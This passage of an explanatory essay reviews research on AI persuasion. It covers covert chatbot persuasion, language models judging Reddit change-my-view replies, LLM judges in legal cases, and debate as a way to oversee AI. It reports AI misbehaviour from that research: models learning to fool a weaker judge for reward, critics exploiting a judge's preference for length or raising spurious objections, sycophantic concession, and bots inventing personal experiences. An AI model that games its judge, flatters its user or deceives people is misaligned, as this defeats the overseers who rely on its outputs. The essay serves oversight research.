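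Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from about zero to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, towards the side the chatbot argued for.

One reason for the gap is that the subject seldom came up. It appeared in 3.4% of the second group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the site to encourage it. Being in the second group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard an argument because of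 their assignment. That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The covert arguments must therefore have been weaker as well as rarer. In a typical conversation that mentioned the subject, the chatbot wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing probably contributed too, because people in the third group answered the questions immediately after their conversation. The covert effect was larger, at about 0.10 standard deviations, among people for whom the subject's last chance to come up was within a day of the final survey, though this comparison was not randomised.

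A side test in the same study suggests how much of a shift lasts. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable towards it or balanced. The favourable version moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101. There is no comparable figure for deltas.

Although the persuasion was restrained, people in the second group were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it.

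Posters on r/changemyview have asked for opposing arguments, so they are much closer to the third group than to the second. The Zurich bots' 17–18% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the same models could change the minds of people who use them for something else.

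## Language models judging the same replies

Chen and colleagues compared language models' judgments of which replies are convincing with those of the posters. They showed eight models the replies in their 3,016 matched pairs, one reply at a time, and asked whether each reply would change the view in the post. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and five from Chinese developers: DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7 and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

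In the main version of the test, the model played the original poster. It was told that it had written the post, shown a challenger's reply and asked whether its view had changed. It answered yes or no and gave a reason. It was given no other information about the poster and none of the other replies.

### Slight agreement with posters

Two readers who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

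*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of replies on which the model and the poster agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Half the replies in this sample had won a delta, so a model that guessed would agree with the posters 50% of the time, however often it said yes.

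GPT-5.5 agreed with posters most often, on 58.9% of replies. Agreement expected by chance was 50%, so its kappa was (0.589 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.178. GPT-4o mini had the lowest kappa, 0.079, which corresponds to about 54% agreement. By a common convention, all eight models showed only "slight" agreement.

The models differed much more in how readily they conceded. The figures below follow from the error rates that Chen and colleagues report for three of them:

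| Model | Winning replies it accepted | Losing replies it accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 0.13 |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 0.11 |

Gemini accepted most replies and GLM rejected most, but neither was good at distinguishing replies that won a delta from those that didn't. Their judgments would be of little use for finding winners on the forum itself, where about 3% of root replies win a delta. Only about 3.3% of the replies Gemini accepted there would be winners, and about 4.2% of those GLM accepted.

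Random variation in the models' answers explains little of this. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer all three times for about 90% of replies. MiniMax did so for only 58.5%, so its even balance of errors may partly reflect inconsistency. The models also agreed with one another more than with posters, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.55. A majority vote among them would therefore keep many of their shared errors.

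No one seems to have repeated the test with a model newer than GPT-5.5. A recent model did best and an older, smaller one did worst, but two models are too few to show a trend.

### Which cues move people and models

Chen and colleagues fitted one regression to the posters' decisions and another to the models' answers, using the same nine features. The table gives the odds ratios they report for eight of the features. The ninth, definitive words in the post, was associated with fewer deltas from both people and models.

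| Feature | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Link in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply's vocabulary differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Lists or similar formatting in the reply | 1.06 (narrowly not significant) | 1.05 |
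| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

Longer replies and replies with links tend to do better with both posters and models. The two groups differ most clearly on novelty. If a reply had a 50% chance of success, a one-unit rise in its dissimilarity from the post would raise that chance to about 53% with posters and lower it to about 48% with models. Replies that stay close to the post seem to do better with models. This could be a weakness in the models, because people often hold a view because they have overlooked something, and a reply that points this out will normally use new words.

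Definitive words were detectably associated with success only for posters, though the two odds ratios are close and Chen and colleagues don't test the difference between them. The odds ratios for formatting are almost the same, and only the one for models is significant. The models' regression includes each reply eight times, once per model, so small associations reach significance more easily there. The difference in significance therefore doesn't show that formatting sways models more than people.

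The last two rows have a different problem. Every post in the sample has as many winning replies as losing ones, so a post's length can't have any raw association with the posters' decisions. The odds ratio of 0.95 appears only because the regression adjusts for other features, such as the length of the reply, so it can't serve as a standard for judging whether models are too reluctant to give up a long post's view. The same applies to a post's use of "I" and "my". But Tan and colleagues, who compared whole threads, found more of these words in posts whose writers changed their minds, so the models' judgments may reflect a real pattern that can't appear in matched pairs.

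### Kinds of claim and kinds of appeal

Models might be expected to agree with posters more about facts than about values. To test this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1, which was not among the eight models, sort the posts by their main claim:

| Type | What the post claims | Example | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Something is good, bad or important | The death penalty is morally unacceptable | 44.7% |
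| Fact | Something is the case | Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers | 28.0% |
| Policy | Something should be done | Marijuana should be legalized | 27.3% |

Agreement with posters was about equally low for all three types of post. Two human annotators who labelled 100 posts agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.45, so the sorting was imprecise and could have hidden modest differences between the types. About 630 of the 2,262 posts make fact claims, and a researcher would need these posts to test whether deltas move people towards the truth.

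GPT-5.1 also labelled each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility (logos, pathos and ethos). A reply could contain more than one.

| Appeals in the reply | Share of replies | Success with posters | Average success with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 1.0% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility only | 0.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Emotion and credibility | about 1.4% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
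| All three | 15.2% | 57.1% | 65.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models give less weight to emotion than people do and more to credibility. The first conclusion rests on about 60 replies that appealed only to emotion. The gap is large enough that it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The evidence on credibility is mixed. Models judged the 900 or so replies that made all three appeals more persuasive than posters did, but those replies also appealed to emotion. When credibility was the only appeal, models and posters responded about equally, but there were only about a dozen such replies.

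*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) found no such gap. It tested eleven models on pairs of arguments in English and German, and they were about as sensitive to emotion as people were. For both groups, emotion usually didn't affect which argument they found more convincing. The result may differ because judging which of two arguments is more convincing is a different task from deciding whether to give up a view.

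### Playing the poster and watching the poster

In a second version of the test, Chen and colleagues told the models that they were impartial observers and asked them to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The rest of the wording stayed almost the same. All eight models became more reluctant to say yes, and all of them now rejected too many winning replies. Gemini changed the most:

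| Gemini's role | Winning replies accepted | Losing replies accepted | All replies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original poster | 84% | 75% | 54% |
| Observer | 24% | 17% | 53% |

Gemini's accuracy hardly changed between the two roles, although most of its answers did. It said yes to about 80% of replies in the first role and 20% in the second, so at least 59% of its answers had to change. Almost exactly that share did, so hardly any can have changed from no to yes. The second role seems to have raised Gemini's threshold for a delta without much changing which replies it found stronger.

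Chen and colleagues argue that the change in all eight models was more than a higher threshold for accepting replies. Acceptance of replies that appealed to reason fell by 23.5 to 26 percentage points, depending on what else they appealed to, compared with 14 to 20 points for other replies. But those other replies make up less than 3% of the sample. Better evidence for their view is that most features' weights moved closer to the posters' when the models were observers. However, the models gave even more weight to "I" and "my" in the post, and the gap between how much models and posters rewarded long replies grew.

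One explanation for the reluctance is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is addressing it. The challenger argues directly with a model that plays the poster, but not with one that observes. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested this kind of pressure on multiple-choice questions. After a model answered, it was either given another model's conflicting answer as a user's follow-up or shown both answers side by side and asked to choose. Models were more likely to adopt the conflicting answer when it came as a follow-up. They were also more likely to adopt it when the follow-up included reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer, and when it was a casual remark rather than a formal critique.

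The observers may also have been using sensible background knowledge. The instructions mention an original poster and deltas, so a model could recognise the forum, where nearly every reply fails. The observers were not told that half of these replies had succeeded. Expecting few deltas was therefore realistic for the forum and wrong only for this sample. This could also explain why the models show the reverse of the third-person effect, people's well-known tendency to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves.

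### Learning from past deltas

The eight models had no examples of which replies had won, and models trained on such examples do somewhat better. Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, trained a neural network on the 2016 corpus to use the order of a reply's sentences and the logical links between them. It picked the winning root reply in 69.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 65.2% for the 2016 study's measures of vocabulary overlap.

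*A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher accuracy on the same pairs. The researchers first asked three models which of two replies was more persuasive. Then they had each model rate both replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as how interesting, shareable, positive and truthful they were. They used these ratings to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees (here 300). They also gave it an estimate of how far each reply would shift beliefs, based on an earlier experiment in which people reported their beliefs before and after reading messages.

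| Model | Chose the winner directly | Ratings and a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 64.9% | 73.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.9% | 82.3% |

Hoang and colleagues conclude that language models are more useful for rating an argument's qualities than for choosing the winner. Part of the improvement must come from training, because the classifier learned from 3,456 pairs with known outcomes, while the models that chose winners directly were given none.

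The 82% also needs checking. Each model rated both replies in one prompt, and Hoang and colleagues do not mention shuffling their order. If the winner usually came first and a model tended to rate the first reply differently, the classifier could have learned to recognise the first reply. Arnaudo and colleagues, who also had models compare pairs of texts, found that position affected the answers, so they randomised the order and corrected for it. Position could explain why Gemma, the worst of the three at choosing winners, gave the most useful ratings. Repeating the test with the replies in random order would show whether position contributed to the 82%.

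In all three classifiers, truthfulness was among the least useful ratings for predicting a delta, while the most useful included how influential, shareable and attention-grabbing a reply seemed. Hoang and colleagues suggest that replies on the forum may vary little in accuracy. The truthfulness rating is also only a model's estimate, because nobody checked the claims. The result is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that more truthful replies are more likely to earn deltas.

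### Whether disagreement is an error

A model used to simulate people makes an error whenever it disagrees with the poster. Chen and colleagues had this use in mind, and they caution against reading their results as evidence that models reason badly. A judge has a different task, and would do better than the poster by rejecting a reply that persuaded the poster through its confident tone.

Errors in the forum's record, such as unread replies that count as failures, are unlikely to explain such low agreement by themselves. Suppose posters never read half of the losing replies and would have given deltas to a fifth of the unread ones. A model that predicted persuasion perfectly would then disagree with the record on 5% of all replies, while GPT-5.5 disagreed on 41%.

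A more likely reason is that much of what decides a delta lies outside the two texts. Human readers, including Guo and colleagues' reservists, have the same difficulty, and Hidey and McKeown's network outperformed novice human judges on the same data. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, which used votes from Debate.org, models did about as well as people, and combining several models' predictions did better. Chen and colleagues did not test human outsiders on their own pairs, so a kappa of 0.178 could mean that models judge arguments differently from people or that it is hard to predict what will persuade a stranger.

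The individual cues suggest that some disagreements would make a model a better judge and others a worse one. Ignoring confident words is sensible if anyone can add them to a weak argument, but penalising new material is not. Giving extra weight to claims of experience would be risky because a challenger can invent them, as the Zurich bots did.

Another standard for a judge is whether its beliefs change as much as the evidence warrants. Bayes' rule gives the right amount:

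odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, someone who thinks a claim is 80% likely has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Evidence four times as probable if the claim is false should reduce those odds to 1 to 1, or 50%.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) applied this standard to models that were given a prosecution or a defence and decided whether to convict. Their beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but with predictable deviations that remained even when they were instructed to follow the rule. Large models could also imitate specific human biases, such as updating towards a preferred conclusion, when the researchers described the bias precisely. Depending on its instructions,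 the same model could therefore imitate a biased person or act as an approximately rational judge. Even a judge that applied the rule perfectly could reach the wrong verdict by misjudging how strong the evidence is.

### Persuading a model in legal cases

Courts need judges who listen to arguments without simply favouring the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how well language models do this. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent lawyers could disagree about the outcome. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judges (various models, most at two reasoning settings) then read the facts and one argument for each side, always by different advocates, and decided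 who should win.

Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each of them win about half the time. For two advocates who win *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> of *n* cases against each other, the judge's persuadability is

*p* = |*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, *p* is 50/200, or 0.25, because that advocate's win rate is 25 percentage points above 50%. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of cases. For the pair with the largest gap, the win rate ranged from 63% to over 90%, depending on the judge.

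A low score can mean that a judge strongly favors one result or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the arguments in some cases to separate these explanations. They also tested one-sided persuasion. A judge first decided a case without any arguments, then received an argument for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to its decision. The table shows four of the twenty judges.

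| Judge | Average win rate of the more successful advocate | Verdict changed when the order was swapped | Verdict changed by one argument in a fresh prompt | Verdict changed by one argument in response to its decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat version | 69% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
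| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano decided almost at random, although its score in the first column makes it look the hardest to persuade. The other columns show that it reversed most of its verdicts when the arguments changed places, and that a single argument usually changed its mind. GPT-5.1 had a similar score in the first column, but this was because it usually kept to its own view of the case. Claude held its view when it met the opposing argument in a fresh prompt, but gave way five times as often when a user presented the argument as an objection to its decision. Kim and Khashabi found the same weakness. It matters less when a judge hears both sides, because there is no single user to agree with.

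Suttle and Lillis also asked whether better legal points or better writing made the difference. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue as an advocate against a copy of itself, and gave only one of the two copies the arguments that the real lawyers had used. The copy with those arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, although only one of these results was statistically significant by itself. Legal content therefore had some effect, but having the real arguments usually gave an advocate only a small advantage.

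Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, a kappa of 0.116, lower than GPT-5.5's agreement with the forum's posters. Both graduates and the model judges ranked GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The models were apparently responding to something in the arguments that the graduates did not value. Because these cases have no agreed answer, the study cannot show whether that made the models' verdicts better or worse.

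## What the records imply for debate as a way to oversee AI

Overseeing AI depends most on whether a judge reaches the right verdict, and legal cases without agreed answers can't show that. AI systems increasingly do work that people can't easily check, but someone still has to decide which answers to trust and which to reward in training. Debate is one proposed way to make those decisions, and researchers have tested it on questions with known answers.

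### The procedure and its central assumption

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a game with a human judge:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
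5. One system's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each to maximise its own chance of winning.

The debates are mainly a training method. Once a system has learned to open with answers it can defend, it can answer users' questions without a debate each time.

In one example, two systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge prefers Bali, which sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The systems follow one line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, without covering every consideration for and against each place.

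A mathematical example shows how a weak judge could check a claim far beyond its own abilities. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong. The other system picks a half it says is wrong, the first system splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and the process repeats. After about 30 rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, if both systems argue perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

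The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who carries out each check correctly. With real systems and people, debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, when both sides play well, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a question for experiments and worry, among other things, that judges will accept whatever fits their existing beliefs.

In their own experiment, two programs debated without using language. Both saw an image of a handwritten digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest one did not have to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance. Neither program could misreport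 a pixel, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

### Consultancy: one AI arguing alone

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half the time, so a judge would score 50% by always believing the expert. They intended consultancy as a worst case of training by human feedback, where a model learns to sound right rather than be right if the people rating it can't tell the difference.

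Many users are in a similar position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that deciding whether to accept one model's answer has the structure of consultancy.

However, consultancy is a weak baseline, because a real assistant is usually right more than half the time. Debate can also be compared with a judge who answers alone, or with double consultancy, in which two experts argue for their answers without responding to each other. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI, the researchers who introduced double consultancy found it the strongest of their baselines.

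### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Most of the early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of typically around 5,000 words. Judges chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

The first results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave online workers 90 seconds with a story and excerpts chosen to support each answer. Adding a written argument for each side did not make the workers more accurate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment, but the debates still did not improve accuracy.

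Michael's group did not let the judge read the story. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read it and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with language models as debaters.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | With consultancy | With neither |
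|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People who could see the story | 72% | – | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Part of debate's advantage over a judge working alone probably comes from the quotations. In the first row, judges had excerpts in both conditions, and the arguments added nothing. In the last two rows, judges working alone had no text. But consultants could also quote the story, and judges did worse with them than with debaters, so having an opponent seems to help too.

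An opponent matters more when the experts are skilled. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges saw through it 87% of the time, which helps explain why consultancy did as well as debate in the third row. Khan and colleagues varied skill directly by having the models write several drafts and keeping the most persuasive one. The more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

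Michael and colleagues also examined why judges of human debates reached wrong verdicts. Their percentages imply about 24 such verdicts. In 11 of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The researchers attributed only two to rhetoric and style, but that number may be too low, because a confident tone can sway a judge without leaving any trace in the transcript.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with language models in every role. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but on the other tasks debate had little or no advantage over judging alone. The researchers then let the consultant choose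 which answer to defend, and judges believed the consultant equally often whether the choice was right or wrong. When a debater chose and an opponent replied, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices than they were with a consultant, and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

The debaters in these experiments received no further training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves, again about stories hidden from the judge, and judges became more accurate.

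### Where debate stands in 2026

Newer studies suggest that debate helps when the opponent knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can check it. The evidence is more encouraging for human judges than for weak models, though it is thin for both.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested less familiar scientific and technical subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each person judged one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

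The debate group started below 50% accuracy, so about half of its improvement would have appeared even if everyone had guessed at random after the debates. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives the final figure a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%, so these judges may have done no better than chance. Unlike the debaters in the story experiments, the models had no source text to quote, which may be one reason accuracy was so far below 88%.

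Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They showed a judge a full programming problem or logic puzzle with a proposed solution, and a critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. The judges improved mainly by endorsing fewer wrong solutions.

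In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling what was correct, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pairing, so most of the benefit came from a single independent criticism.

Competition between the models may not be essential either. In 10 of 12 conditions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak model judges were more accurate when the two stronger models worked to resolve their disagreement than when they debated.

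*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of debate as a training method. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its solutions correct. Without a critic to oppose it, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when an automatic answer checker gave the rewards.

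In early runs, the critic began writing much longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The benefits appeared only after the researchers limited the number of words. They also describe a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

### How a judge differs from a poster

Deltas carry no label for truth, so the forum's records can't show whether debate leads judges to right answers. They can suggest what else might influence a judge. How far each finding applies depends on how the judge's situation differs from the poster's:

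| | Original poster | Judge in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Holds a view and defends it in public | Has no side to defend, but may have prior beliefs |
| Reason for taking part | Chose the subject and asked for challenges | Has the job of deciding a question someone else chose |
| Arguments | Many challengers, usually with no advocate for the poster's side | One advocate for each answer |
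| Attention | Can stop reading at any time | Should read both sides before deciding |
| Question | Often about values or policy | Usually factual in experiments |
| Decision | Any number of deltas, or none | Picks one answer |

The findings on timing and long exchanges apply least to debate. They depend largely on when posters stop reading or concede, whereas a judge reads a fixed transcript before deciding. Debate also has no equivalent of the forum's roughly 3% persuasion rate, because one side always wins.

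Findings about saving face probably apply only weakly to debate. A challenger who grants a point may make it easier for a poster to back down from a public position, but a judge has no such position. Conceding may even hurt a debater, because a system that abandons its line of argument loses under the rules that Irving and colleagues propose. Status matters less too, since an anonymous debater has no delta count, although the randomised trial suggests that judges shouldn't see one if there were one.

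Prior beliefs still matter, because judges can have strong views they haven't stated. In the debates Michael and colleagues ran, nearly all judges started close to 50–50, since the stories were fictional and unfamiliar. A judge who already has an opinion about vaccines or taxes is more like a forum poster. This makes the forum evidence more relevant to debates on contested public questions than to debates on coding problems.

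Length is the style cue that most clearly matters in both settings. It was the strongest of the cues that Chen and colleagues linked to success among both posters and models, and the Gemini critic discovered it unprompted. False testimony is also a danger in both settings. A debater could invent experiences, as the Zurich bots did, unless the rules require evidence that the judge can verify.

The models' preference for replies that stay close to the post's vocabulary is also worrying for debate, because a model judge with the same preference would disadvantage a critic who raised a flaw the first speaker didn't mention.

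The size of a cue's effect on the forum is a poor guide to its danger in training. Challengers wrote their replies by hand, without testing thousands of versions on the same reader. The odds ratio of 1.07 for definitive words applies to the ordinary range of human writing, but a system trained to win can go far outside that range. It can also combine many small advantages, or find one that no researcher thought to measure.

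### A toy model of a judge

A simple model helps separate two ways in which style can harm a judge. It is purely illustrative. Suppose the judge forms an overall impression of how much stronger the honest side is. That impression is the sum of the honest side's advantage in substance, *d*, its advantage in style, *s*, and a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The judge picks the honest side whenever the total is above zero, so

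probability of a right verdict = Φ(*d* + *s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A negative *s* means that the dishonest side has the better style. With *d* = 1, the model gives:

| Style advantage of the honest side | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0) | 84% |
| *s* = −0.5 | 69% |
| *s* = −1 | 50% |
| Varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 | 76% |

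In the last row, style adds random error, or noise, because it favours the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others. The two sources of error together have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and Φ(1/1.41) is 76%. In the second and third rows, style is a bias because it favours the dishonest side every time.

Noise lowers accuracy, but as long as *d* is positive it can't push average accuracy below 50%. In training, the honest side would win 76% of debates, so training would still reward honesty, though less than with a judge unaffected by style. At *s* = −1 the two strategies win equally often and training favours neither, while below −1 it rewards dishonesty.

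Noise can also turn into bias during training. If some phrasings happen to impress the judge, debaters will learn to use them. When both sides learn equally well, *s* may return to roughly zero. The danger comes from styles that help a false answer more than a true one, such as using length or jargon to hide a weak step.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large *s* might be. In its experiment, 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. Rewriting one side to exploit a common weakness in human judgment moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Because the judges were right only about half the time, this shift corresponds to an *s* of about 0.2. The forum gives a similar figure. In its matched pairs, the longer root reply won about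 60% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of about 0.25, including the effect of any extra substance in the longer reply.

With *d* = 1, a style disadvantage of 0.2 would lower accuracy from 84% to 79%. But *d* varies greatly between settings. If *s* was near zero on average, *d* was about 1 in the human debates about stories, where accuracy was 84%, and about 0.2 where Carro and colleagues found 57.6% accuracy. In the detective debates, *d* was close to zero, so a style disadvantage of 0.2 would make the judge wrong more often than right. Modest style effects therefore do the most harm on questions where judges can barely follow the substance, which are also the questions that most need oversight.

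Speaking order may be another source of error. The judges of the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the same side opened every debate about a given story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

### When the most persuasive methods are the least accurate

The largest experiment on persuasion by AI suggests that style and substance can be hard to tell apart. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with an opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people whom no model had tried to persuade.

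The models received one of eight instructions on how to argue. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values were less effective than giving information. Across the eight instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

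This agrees with the forum records, where longer replies and replies with links succeed more often. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a language model and professional fact-checkers, and found that the instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Participants were apparently responding to the amount of information they received, without being able to tell how much of it was true.

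On the pessimistic reading, debate would train systems to do the same, because it rewards winning. A debater who makes 25 claims in one turn may win because the opponent has no room to answer them all. If refuting a claim takes three times as many words as making it, an opponent with the same word limit can answer only a third of them. The rest would look like substance to the judge but work as style, and *s* would favour whichever side cared less about accuracy.

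But these participants had no opponent to warn them, so their conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate. One of Hackenburg and colleagues' training methods was to generate at least 12 possible responses at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Khan and colleagues selected drafts in much the same way, and found that this misled judges in consultancy but helped them in debate. They measured the accuracy of verdicts, not of individual claims, but the comparison suggests that pressure to persuade does less harm when an opponent can respond.

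Under the rules that Irving and colleagues propose, exposing one false claim is enough to win, so packing a speech with claims is risky. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, a speech with 25 claims has a 93% chance of containing a false one. The rule would also punish careful debaters, because even with a 2% error rate, 25 claims have a 40% chance of including a mistake. Michael and colleagues chose not to tell their judges to punish every exposed lie as harshly as possible, partly because honest debaters make mistakes.

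This defence works only if the opponent can recognise the false claim and the judge can confirm that it is false. Verified quotations made that possible in the story experiments. Claims about the effects of a tax or an immigration policy are harder to settle in a few short statements, and a dishonest opponent can just as easily accuse a true claim of being false. No one seems to have tested whether an opponent cancels the advantage of inaccurate information on such political questions. A direct test would give the same persuasive model an informed opponent in half of its conversations and compare how often people come to believe its false claims.

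## Ways to reduce the influence of style on a judge

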